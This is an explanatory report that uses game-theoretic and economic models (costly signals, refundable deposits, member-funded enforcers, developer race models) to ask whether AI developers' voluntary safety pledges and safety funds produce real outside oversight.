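# Whether Safety Funds and Voluntary Commitments by AI Developers Deliver Real Oversight

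## What safety pledges promise and what counts as oversight

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, they have publicly promised to test models before release, publish policies on dangerous capabilities, let outsiders check their work and pay for research. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required the company to make them. Governments hosted many of the signings, and a few of the promises included funding.

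A company is under oversight when someone outside its management can get the facts about its conduct, judge them against a standard and cause a change. That person or body might be a regulator, a court or an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices and is not owned by the developer. Promises and money can help bring about oversight, but a company can supply plenty of both and remain closed to outside scrutiny.

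### The promises since 2023

- July 2023: seven companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, made the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- October 2023: four developers announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund for research, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).
- November 2023: at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).
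- May 2024: sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced.
- February 2026: global and Indian developers promised to study how people use AI in practice and to evaluate models in more languages, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).
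- September 2026: six companies signed a one-page White House accord on internal and external controls, which President Trump called "morally binding", as reported by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The safety frameworks in the Seoul agreement are companies' published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The core of a framework is usually what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release the model only in a form that reliably kept even a determined user from getting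 that advice. The developer would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

A company can adopt an if-then rule by itself, or a regulator can enforce the same rule. The difference is who decides whether the "if" condition has been met, which takes considerable judgment. Testers can't run the ideal experiment of letting amateurs try to build a weapon, so they rely on easier substitutes such as biology questions. A model that fails these tests may still succeed with a better prompt or more tools.

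### Grants, deposits, participation funds and bare promises

News reports and company statements often put four quite different arrangements under the heading of "commitments to safety".

A grant pledge is a promise to give money for safety work, but it does not make the giver forfeit money for behaving badly. One example is the AI Safety Fund, whose supporters include AI companies and charitable foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

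A refundable deposit is money that a party gives to a third party and gets back only if it keeps an agreement, much like a tenant's security deposit. For example, an AI developer could deposit $500 million with a bank for two years and agree to lose the money if an arbitrator finds that it released a model without the tests it had promised.

A participation fund pays parties enough to make joining an agreement worthwhile. If a treaty bans a cheap refrigerant, for example, poorer countries might stay out unless the fund covers the extra cost of the substitute. Such funds matter most when an agreement has a participation threshold, the minimum number of members it needs to take effect, because a few absentees can then stop it from starting.

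The White House accord of September 2026 is an unfunded voluntary commitment. It has no penalties and no enforcement mechanism, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted.

A headline figure for "safety money" means little unless readers know who pays it, who receives it and who can lose it. Another kind of money, dedicated revenue, is income that a rule assigns to oversight, such as a levy on developers' sales that pays for an inspectorate. An inspectorate funded this way does not have to rely on someone's goodwill for its budget each year.

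### Why a company might break a promise it meant

Competition can lead a developer to break even a sincere safety pledge. Suppose two developers each promise to hold back every new model for three months of testing. Using invented profit figures, each earns 10 if both wait and 7 if neither does. If only one waits, it earns 3 and its rival earns 12. Each developer earns more by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both may end up with 7 although both would have preferred 10. A developer that releases early while the other waits is free riding, because it benefits from the other's restraint without showing any itself. But a developer may also break its promise because it fears being left with 3, so even one that would gladly wait if its rival did needs to know that the rival is waiting.

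A second problem is that a pledge may not hold over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two obstacles that have counterparts in business. In a "type shift", the people in charge change, or the same people come to want something else. A company might get a new chief executive or controlling investor, or its founders might change their minds once a great deal of money is at stake. In a "power shift", the rewards for breaking the promise outgrow the penalty. A fine that would have hurt a small laboratory may be a minor expense once the laboratory has a very popular product.

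The comparison is limited because a state with an overwhelming military advantage might be impossible for anyone to constrain, whereas a company normally remains subject to courts and tax offices. In principle, a company should be easier to bind than a superpower, if someone puts its promise into a form that a court or another body can enforce.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Being sincere when signing does not make a promise credible. The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible.

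### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a statement or action that requires the sender to give something up, so others may learn more from it than from words alone. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek classified these signals by whether the sender bears the loss now or later and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next. This gives four kinds, which Patell and Guest adopted. The table gives examples for an AI company.

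| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the company pays only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that customers would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A research grant already paid |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The yearly upkeep of a testing centre |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the company recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A refundable deposit |

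Some arithmetic shows why the third column matters. Let V be what a company would gain by breaking its promise and m the size of the cost. With tied hands, the company ends up with 0 if it keeps its word and V − m if it does not, so it keeps its word only when m is at least as large as V. Patell and Guest derive the same condition for an aggressive state in their model. With a sunk cost, the company ends up with −m if it keeps its word and V − m if it does not. The cost cancels out, so the company still gains V by breaking its promise. The same is true of installment costs if the company must pay them whatever it does.

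A deposit works like tied hands, except that the company has already handed over the money. Its size must account for the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a broken promise. If breaking the promise is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the deposit must be at least $200 million to remove the profit from cheating. If a power shift later raises the gain from cheating to $500 million, the same promise needs a $2 billion deposit.

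A press release counts as tying hands only if somebody will notice a breach, care about it and be able to punish the company. Otherwise it is what game theorists call cheap talk, words that carry no penalty and so prove little. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classified public commitments to test AI models as tying hands. That seems right, but it leaves open how strongly any particular announcement binds the company.

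*Grants.* A grant is a sunk cost once the company has paid it, and an installment cost if the company has irrevocably promised yearly payments. It could still reveal something about a company's character if only conscientious companies were willing to pay. Patell and Guest doubt this is true of states, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being trusted and will accept the same costs to look restrained. A reckless developer might reason the same way. Patell and Guest add that research spending is a weaker signal when the spender would have paid for much of the research anyway. One example is research on making models follow their developers' specifications, which serves the developers' own interests.

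The cost of a deposit depends on the depositor's conduct, which is why Patell and Guest rank reducible costs among the more promising signals. They also identify three problems with handing assets to a third party. If the depositor gets its money back on a fixed date, it can behave until then and cheat the day after. A sum large enough to deter cheating may be too large for anyone to agree to. And a powerful enough depositor might take the assets back, although this applies much more to a state than to a company.

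Even a penalty of the right size does not show who is trustworthy. In the basic tied-hands model, restrained and aggressive states send the same signal, and the aggressive state then behaves because the penalty for misbehaving would be too high. This is good enough for oversight, and perhaps better than evidence of character, because outsiders do not have to guess what executives are like.

Quek tested how ordinary people read such signals in four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017, one for each kind of cost. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat. They rated how likely the country was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. When the country would recover the cost by following through, the average rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost increased. With sunk costs, it went from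 3.42 to 2.99 to 4.27, though the dip was not statistically significant. A small cost also did not raise ratings in the experiments on tied hands and installment costs.

These results tentatively favour deposits. The scenario involved a threat of war rather than a promise of caution, and the ratings measured belief, not conduct. Ratings for a cost of zero ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, so the wording alone seems to have affected them considerably. Comparing ratings within one experiment is therefore safer than comparing them across experiments.

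### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

The definition of oversight can be turned into a test:

1. Can an outsider see the relevant facts?
2. Is the outsider independent of the company for money and permission?
3. Does a bad finding have consequences?
4. Does the arrangement last when it becomes costly?

The facts relevant to oversight include test results, accidents and models still in development. A published safety framework describes what a company intends to do, and outsiders need other records to learn whether the company did it.

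An evaluator's independence depends on both its funding and its access to models, because a company can decline to renew its contract after a harsh report or withdraw that access. Dedicated revenue addresses the first risk, and a legal right of access addresses the second. An evaluator may well have one of these protections without the other.

Consequences might be a delayed release, a forfeited deposit or a fine. Publishing a bad finding also counts as a consequence if customers, investors or officials act on it. Even a heavy penalty deters very little if nobody can discover the breach.

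Endurance is the hardest to judge in advance, because a firm arrangement and a flimsy one look alike until keeping the promise requires a sacrifice. Until then, the best available clue is who has the power to amend the terms or withdraw. If the company can do either alone, a change in its leadership or interests may be enough to end the arrangement.

An invented company, Larch, gives $10 million to university research on AI safety and admits no inspectors. The professors can study whatever Larch has released to the public, but they cannot see its internal test results or the model it is training now, so the answer to the first question is no. On the second, the professors may be free in their opinions, particularly if Larch has paid the whole sum in advance, but Larch is not obliged to give them any access. On the third, if one of them publishes an alarming result, Larch need not change anything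 and loses none of the grant money. On the fourth, Larch cannot take back money it has already paid, but it can decline to give more, and there is no inspection to continue.

The research may be excellent, and it may eventually make other companies safer. But Larch would be under far less oversight than a rival that gave the universities no money but let a regulator's staff read its test results and had to hold back a release when they objected.

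## Models of agreements backed by refundable deposits or member-funded enforcement

Countries that sign a treaty have no regulator above them, and companies that make a pact ahead of any law are in much the same position. Both must set up and fund their own enforcer. Economists have modelled how that might work, mostly for climate treaties. They can use these models to calculate fairly precisely how large a penalty must be and how many parties will join.

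### A coalition that pays its own enforcer

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) models n identical players, who can each contribute either one unit or nothing to something that benefits everybody. The players might be countries cutting emissions, or developers running safety tests that lower a risk to all of them. Each unit contributed is worth b to every player and costs its contributor c.

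The model assumes that b is smaller than c, so a player that contributes alone loses money, and that nb is larger than c, so the group as a whole gains from every contribution. Take ten players with b = 3 and c = 9. A lone contributor pays 9 and gets back 3. If all ten contribute, each pays 9 and receives 30, for a net gain of 21.

Suppose s of the players form a coalition and all contribute. Each member gains bs − c and each outsider gains bs. Membership is worthwhile only if bs is at least c, so the coalition needs at least c/b members, which is three in this example. With exactly three, the members break even and the seven outsiders gain 9 each without contributing.

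A larger coalition would be better for everyone in it, but it would not last. In a coalition of five, each member gains 6, but a member that leaves gains 12, because the other four still gain 3 each and keep contributing. Leaving any coalition larger than three raises a member's gain by c − b = 6. A member of a coalition of three has no such incentive, because the other two would each lose 3 if they kept contributing, so they would stop. No outsider wants to become the fourth member either, since its gain would drop from 9 to 3. Economists call such a coalition stable, because no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

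The analysis so far assumes, like most earlier models of stable coalitions, that members automatically keep their word. McEvoy and colleagues allow for cheating. A member that secretly contributes nothing saves 9 and loses only the 3 it would have gained from its own unit, so cheating is also worth c − b = 6. To prevent this, each member pays a fee x to an enforcer, which audits members at random and fines any cheat it catches. Each unit of money buys α audits, so the s members together buy αsx audits and each faces an audit with probability p = αx.

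An honest member ends up with bs − c − x. A cheat expects b(s − 1) − x − pf, where f is the fine. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for honesty:

pf ≥ c − b

The members want to pay the enforcer as little as possible, so they choose the fee that only just meets this condition. Putting αx in place of p gives

x = (c − b)/(αf)

The fee adds to the cost of belonging, so bs now has to cover c + x. The smallest worthwhile coalition is the first whole number that satisfies

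s ≥ c/b + (c − b)/(bαf)

If an audit costs 4, then α = 0.25. With a fine of 8, the fee is 6/(0.25 × 8) = 3 and the chance of an audit is 0.75. The expected fine is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which equals the gain from cheating. Membership now costs 12 instead of 9, so the coalition needs four members, whose fees total 12 and pay for three audits.

| Members | Gain per member if nobody can cheat | Gain per member after paying the enforcer | Gain per outsider |
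|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 21 | 18 | No outsiders |

The four members only break even, while the six outsiders gain 12 each. Oddly, the need to pay for enforcement has increased the number of contributors. The earlier paper that introduced this enforcement model, *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006), showed that this can make the whole group better off. Here the total gain rises from 63 to 72, though the outsiders receive all 72. The total would rise in any group of more than seven players with these costs. If all ten players joined and paid the same fee, the total would be 180, so the stable coalition achieves 40% of what is possible. Even the rise to four contributors is a theoretical prediction, and when McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues had students play the game, contributions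 fell.

By the same formula, no agreement will form if audits are too expensive. If an audit cost 40 instead of 4, the fee would be 30 and the coalition would need 13 members, more than the group has. A fine below 6 leaves cheating profitable even if the enforcer audits every member.

Auditors also make mistakes, and McEvoy and Stranlund allow for two kinds. Let u be the chance that an audit condemns an honest member and v the chance that it clears a cheat. The condition for honesty becomes

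p(1 − u − v)f ≥ c − b

If audits miss one cheat in four but never accuse the innocent, the enforcer has to audit every member, the fee rises to 4 and the coalition needs five members. If the rates of missed cheats and false accusations add up to 1 or more, a cheat is no more likely to be fined than an honest member, and no agreement can form. Honest members pay some fines they do not owe long before that point. McEvoy and Stranlund's formula for the size of the coalition leaves out these wrongful fines, so it may understate how many members the agreement needs. Both kinds of error seem likely whenever the standard calls for judgment, as when an evaluator decides whether a model has a dangerous capability.

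The model probably overstates the prospects of voluntary pacts among AI developers in another way, because its outsiders gain only from other players' contributions. A developer that stayed out of a testing pact could also take customers from members that release their models later.

### Replacing the fine with a deposit

The coalition model assumes that the enforcer can collect the fine, but a sovereign state can refuse to pay, and a company can dispute the fine in court for years. A deposit avoids this problem because the enforcer already holds the money.

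Suppose each member hands over D before anyone decides whether to contribute. An honest member ends up with bs − c and gets D back. A cheat ends up with b(s − 1) and gets D back unless the enforcer catches it. Honesty pays if

pD ≥ c − b

This is the earlier condition with D in place of f. In the example, a deposit of 6 is enough if the enforcer catches every cheat, and 12 is enough if it catches half.

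A coalition can therefore save on audits by requiring larger deposits. If it raises the deposit from 8 to 24, it can cut the chance of an audit from 0.75 to 0.25 and the fee from 3 to 1. If members could have earned 5 percent on the extra money elsewhere and the enforcer pays no interest, the larger deposit costs each of them another 0.8, which is less than the 2 they save in fees. It could cost more than it saves for a member that is short of cash or has to borrow the money.

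McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, recommends deposits for treaties because nations have no strong body above them to impose penalties. A penalty deters cheating only if it is large enough and the parties believe it will be imposed. McEvoy starts with a simple model, then considers imperfect monitoring, uncertainty, partial participation and reputation. The running example illustrates roughly why each matters.

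When monitoring is imperfect, deposits have to be larger, and honest members risk losing them. Suppose members who cheat lose their deposits half the time and honest members lose theirs one time in ten. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 0.4, so it takes a deposit of 15 to deter a member who would gain 6 by cheating. An honest member would lose 1.5 on average, which might be enough to keep a careful company from signing.

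Uncertainty is a problem because members have to set the deposit before they know how much they could gain by cheating. If contributing turns out to cost either 9 or 15, the gain from cheating is either 6 or 12. A deposit of 9 would cover the average gain but would be too small when the gain is 12. Concern for reputation reduces the deposit needed. Under perfect monitoring, if exposure as a cheat would cost a member 2 in lost business, a deposit of 4 would deter cheating as well as a deposit of 6 would without that loss.

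Partial participation is harder to deal with, because outsiders have no deposit to lose. A participation threshold could help. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten players have signed and paid, a player that refuses gives up a gain of 21 and gets nothing. But the other nine would still gain 18 each by going ahead without it. The player that refuses may well expect them to do so, and it would then collect 27 as an outsider. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a deposit agreement with a membership requirement in the laboratory.

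### A deposit scheme for a climate treaty

Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, turned the idea into a plan for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for richer countries. Each country would pay a significant sum when it ratified the new treaty, then more every year until the period covered by its emissions target began. At the end of that period, countries that had met their targets would get everything back, and the others would lose some or all of their money. The proposal includes a simplified model with two countries and a numerical example with the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe.

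An international secretariat would hold the deposits and pay interest on those it returned, according to *Effective climate agreement not likely* (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014), an article for the Research Council of Norway, which funded the project. Each country's total deposit would be at least as large as its cost of cutting emissions. In the coalition model, the minimum deposit is therefore c, or 9, although a country gains only c − b, or 6, by cheating. The extra 3 allows for poor monitoring, since a deposit of 9 still deters cheating if the secretariat catches two cheats in three.

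Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, described the penalties in more detail. The further a country missed its target, the more money it would lose. It would also forfeit money if it stopped paying its instalments, and the treaty could impose the same penalty if it withdrew. Under the Kyoto rules, by contrast, a country that missed its target was supposed to punish itself with deeper cuts later, and it could avoid even that by leaving.

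Hovi and colleagues expect the other members to impose the penalty because they would benefit from it. But if AI companies stood to share a rival's forfeited deposit and also decided who had broken the rules, they would have a reason to find a breach where there was none. A deposit scheme for AI developers would therefore need a judge with no claim on the money.

A country can free ride on a climate treaty by breaking its promise, withdrawing, or never making a serious promise. Hovi and colleagues argue that a treaty has to prevent all three, because free riders will otherwise use whichever option remains. Deposits work well against cheating and withdrawal but do much less to make a country join.

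Hovi and colleagues point out that countries differ too much in wealth, emissions and vulnerability for the treaty to take effect only when every country has accepted a demanding target and paid its deposit. It is also not believable that all the others would give up on cooperating because one had refused. Countries in financial trouble might be unable to find the money. A treaty that let some countries stay out could even end up with less cooperation than one without deposits. Hovi and colleagues therefore think the scheme would need other measures alongside it, such as trade restrictions against countries that refuse to join.

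A weak promise causes the same problem. An AI developer could deposit $500 million and promise to run only the tests it already planned to run. It would then keep its promise and get all its money back with interest, even though the deposit had not changed its behavior.

### Would anyone agree to it?

Amundsen and colleagues report that Hovi, who led the Norwegian project, saw little chance of governments adopting the scheme even if someone solved all the practical problems, because strict enforcement was not politically feasible.

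UN climate talks work by consensus, which in effect gives the most reluctant countries a veto. China objected on principle to outside intervention in its affairs and, according to Hovi in 2014, would not even accept international monitoring of its emissions. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre quote an Indian statement that developing countries did not need a compliance regime because their targets would remain voluntary.

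*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, a later article on the same negotiations, attributes much of this resistance to self-interest. Countries that expect to meet their targets lose little from strict enforcement and gain some assurance that others will meet theirs, while countries that doubt they can comply see mainly the penalty. More demanding targets put more countries in doubt, so opposition to enforcement is greatest when enforcement is most needed. Negotiators can win these countries over by lowering the targets until everyone is sure of meeting them, but that leaves very little to enforce.

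The evidence for this account is partly anecdotal. It includes an observer's impression that the United States, Canada and the European Union favoured enforcement under Kyoto because each assumed another country would be the one in trouble. Canada later withdrew from the treaty.

A smaller group might have better prospects. Countries willing to accept enforcement could first bind one another and then use trade measures to bring in the rest. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* treats this as the most promising route. But Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre considered an agreement that began with only China and the United States, which together produced 42% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at the time, and concluded that a gradual approach was probably infeasible too.

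The objection also applies to a deposit scheme that AI developers negotiate among themselves. The developers least sure of keeping their promises have the most reason to stay out or to insist on weak terms. The objection is weaker if a government sets the rules, because a legislature can require a deposit from every company that wants to sell in its market, even if some of them object. The deposit would then secure a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment.

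### Deposits in an agreement with an end date

Many agreements last for a fixed term, and game theory suggests that they are hard to sustain. Suppose two developers promise to test their models thoroughly for three years. In the last year, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each does better by breaking the promise. Both can foresee this, so keeping the promise in the second year would not secure cooperation in the third, and they break it in the second year as well. The same reasoning applies to the first year, so they never cooperate, although both would have preferred three years of cooperation. If the agreement had no end date, each year's behaviour could affect the next, and patient developers could keep cooperating.

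*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how to stop the unravelling with a series of small deposits. In each round, the players act, see what everyone has done, and then each decide whether to pay the next instalment to a neutral holder. If everyone cooperates and pays to the end, everyone gets their money back. The first player to break the agreement or skip a payment loses everything it has paid. The others stop cooperating with that player but still get their own deposits back at the end.

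The paper's simplest example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the testing race between two developers. In each round, each player earns r, a number between 0 and 1, if both cooperate, and 0 if both break the agreement. If only one breaks it, that player earns 1. Players discount future earnings by a factor of δ per round.

Suppose the game lasts three rounds, with r = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so that 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. Under the paper's conditions, the cheapest plan is for each player to pay 0.1 after the first round and 0.4 after the second, and to get 0.5 back after the third. Working backwards shows why it holds together:

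- In the third round, a player that cooperates earns 0.5 and gets back 0.5. A player that breaks the agreement earns 1 and loses the deposit, so it does no better.
- In the second round, a player that cooperates earns 0.5, pays in 0.4 and looks forward to a third round worth 1, or 0.9 after discounting. That makes 1 in all. A player that breaks the agreement earns 1 now and nothing later, so again it does no better.
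- In the first round, a player that cooperates earns 0.5, pays in 0.1 and looks forward to 0.9. That makes 1.3, against 1 for breaking the agreement.

Each player earns 1.3 in present value with deposits and would have earned nothing without them. The only cost is 0.055, from the delay in getting the money back. If cooperation paid 0.6 per round instead of 0.5, two rounds and a single deposit of 0.4 would be enough.

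However long the game lasts, the final stake must be at least 1 − r, the gain from breaking the agreement in the last round. This corresponds to the deposit of c − b in the coalition model when the enforcer catches every cheat. Salizzoni and colleagues also checked payoffs from well-known studies of the prisoner's dilemma and found that two or three rounds were enough for most of them. But the players must be patient, since r must be greater than 1 − δ. If r is lower, cooperation would fail even in an endless game.

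The paper's main theorem covers a much wider class of games. In an endless game, the threat of permanently losing the others' cooperation can keep players to a pattern of play. If that threat makes every player strictly better off complying than deviating, suitable deposits can sustain the same pattern in a long enough finite game. At every stage, it is in each player's own interest to pay the next instalment.

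The proof relies on instalments whose present value stays small while the total deposit grows. With r = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, endless cooperation is worth 5 and breaking the agreement is worth 1, a margin of 4. The proof sets each instalment at (1 − δ)/2 times the margin, or 0.2. Because later payments are discounted, the present value of all the instalments never exceeds 2, even before counting the refund. But the deposit itself keeps growing and reaches 10 after 50 rounds. In a long enough game, small payments can therefore build a stake large enough to protect cooperation in the final rounds.

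Equal instalments are simple but wasteful, because the holder keeps early payments for longer. In the three-round example, paying the whole 0.5 after the first round would also keep both players to the agreement, but the delay would cost 0.095 instead of 0.055. Salizzoni and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including the 2012 climate plan, for demanding a single stake before the game begins. The climate plan actually spread the payments over several years, although it collected all of them before the emissions targets took effect.

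The cheapest schedule is also the most fragile, because in the second and third rounds of the example a player earns exactly the same by cheating as by being honest. A slight error in estimating the payoffs could therefore tip a player into cheating. A designer can add a safety margin, but this brings larger payments earlier and costs the players more. Salizzoni and colleagues recommend such early payments for international agreements where the main danger is that a party will leave soon after joining.

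The usual punishment in these models is also blunt, because everybody stops cooperating after a single breach. If developers responded to one company's broken promise by abandoning their own safety tests, much of the harm would fall on the public. The paper shows that the group can use a gentler response if it collects larger deposits. In one example, eight players each contribute 1 per round to a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally, so each earns a net 1. If one player cheats and four of the others keep contributing, the cheat still earns 1 per round, as much as it did by cooperating, so only the deposit deters cheating.

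The reasoning also extends to some changing situations, such as a fishery whose stock rises and falls. It requires an upper limit, known in advance, on how much a player could gain from a single breach. A developer and its backers may not be able to name that limit, because a shift in power can greatly increase the gain. Smaller instalments do not solve this, because the final stake must still match the most the company might gain from a breach.

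### Who holds the money

Salizzoni and colleagues say that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". The players don't have to bind themselves, since paying and cooperating are in their interest at every step. But this depends on their belief that the holder will return the money only to those who kept the agreement. The deposit deters nothing if a player expects the holder to give in and refund everyone, and a player that expects the holder to keep the money regardless won't pay in.

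The holder has to see each player's actions and payments, keep the money safe, and follow a refund rule fixed before the game starts. A holder that leaves the deposits alone should easily stay solvent, because it never owes a player more than that player paid in. The theorem leaves open who receives a forfeited deposit. It could go to the other players or to the holder, but a holder that kept it would have the same reason as a rival to find a breach. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that the holder could be a smart contract, a program that releases money automatically when set conditions are met. Someone would still have to report whether the players had met the conditions.

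Companies, unlike rival governments, could have a bank hold the deposits under an escrow contract that a court would enforce. But the model assumes that the holder sees every action perfectly, and Salizzoni and colleagues leave imperfect monitoring for later work. A bank cannot tell whether a developer ran its safety tests properly, so an outside evaluator would have to check and report to it. If the developer refused to let the evaluator in, the bank would have no finding against the developer and would have to return the deposit, unless the contract treated the refusal as a breach.

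## Models of commitment in a race between AI developers

In the coalition model, a player that cheats saves what it would have contributed and still benefits from the others' efforts. A developer that breaks a testing pact could gain far more, because an early release might win it the market that all the developers were competing for. Deterring it therefore takes a larger penalty, and each developer has more reason to fear that a rival will cheat first.

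### What a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers as AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three.

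A developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving early, including better odds of becoming the market leader, but counts only a third of the danger it adds because the other two developers bear the rest. When the developers choose separately, each spends half its computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximized their joint profits would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. These figures are illustrations of the incentives, not forecasts, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%.

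One developer's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If only one developer slows to the pace that rule sets, its rivals cut the share of their computing power devoted to research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not hold, because each could still gain by speeding up.

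Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no limit on speed and does not require companies to publish the audit results. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the developers would offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. With the same increase and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

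### Does greater danger make developers more careful?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger, however great, would not restrain everyone if the race is already under way and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, sets out the payoffs in Tan's model in a simple form. Let V be the value of the new AI system, π the chance that it is safe, S the loser's share of the value, I the cost of deploying it and D each side's loss in a catastrophe. The developer that deploys first expects

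(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

Both expressions contain the same loss from catastrophe, so that loss doesn't affect which is larger. With invented figures of V = 100, π = 0.5, S = 0.1, I = 10 and D = 100, deploying first is worth −15 and coming second is worth −45. Each developer would rather deploy, although it expects to lose by doing so. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −465 and −495, and deploying would still be better by 30.

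This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities outpace that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, restraint can sustain itself but unconditional racing cannot.

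The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether developers can see and respond to one another in time. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models could thus help developers keep their promises and help the public check that they do.

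### Voluntary signing with a sanction

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers who choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. A safe developer bears a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. In each round, the two share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish a race of about W rounds wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

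The paper's main examples use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With a 60% risk of disaster, the average payoffs per round, including the prize, are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both earn more when both are safe (51 each) than when both are unsafe (31 each). This conflict arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to choose safety without outside pressure. Below it, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues treat risk-taking as the better outcome and any rule that discourages it as over-regulation.

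They then let developers sign an agreement to be safe, which takes effect only if both sign. There are five types of developer:

| Type | Signs? | Behaviour under an agreement | Behaviour without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not apply | Unsafe |
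| Safe non-signer | No | Does not apply | Safe |

Only cheats face punishment. An enforcer can slow a cheat down, which also slows the enforcer somewhat, or an outside institution can punish the cheat. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy the types that earn more, and Han and colleagues calculate which types prevail in the long run.

When peers punish, open risk-takers prevail at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the middle range, and safe non-signers at higher risks. The results are similar when an institution punishes instead.

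Punishing all risk-taking, whether or not a developer has signed anything, does worse than voluntary agreements in two situations. If punishment harms the punisher little and the target a lot, it suppresses risk-taking even at low risks, where suppressing it counts as a loss in the model. If punishment harms the punisher a lot, much unsafe behaviour remains in the middle range of risk. Voluntary agreements do better there because an enforcer also takes risks when its partner refuses to sign, so a developer gains no head start by refusing.

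In the model, the agreement works because signers who cheat are punished. At a 60% risk, a developer paired with an honest signer earns 61 by cheating and 51 by keeping its promise, so signing alone does not change behaviour. In the main examples, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. When punishment is inefficient, some cheats survive among the signers. The White House accord has no penalty, so these results give no reason to expect it to change behaviour.

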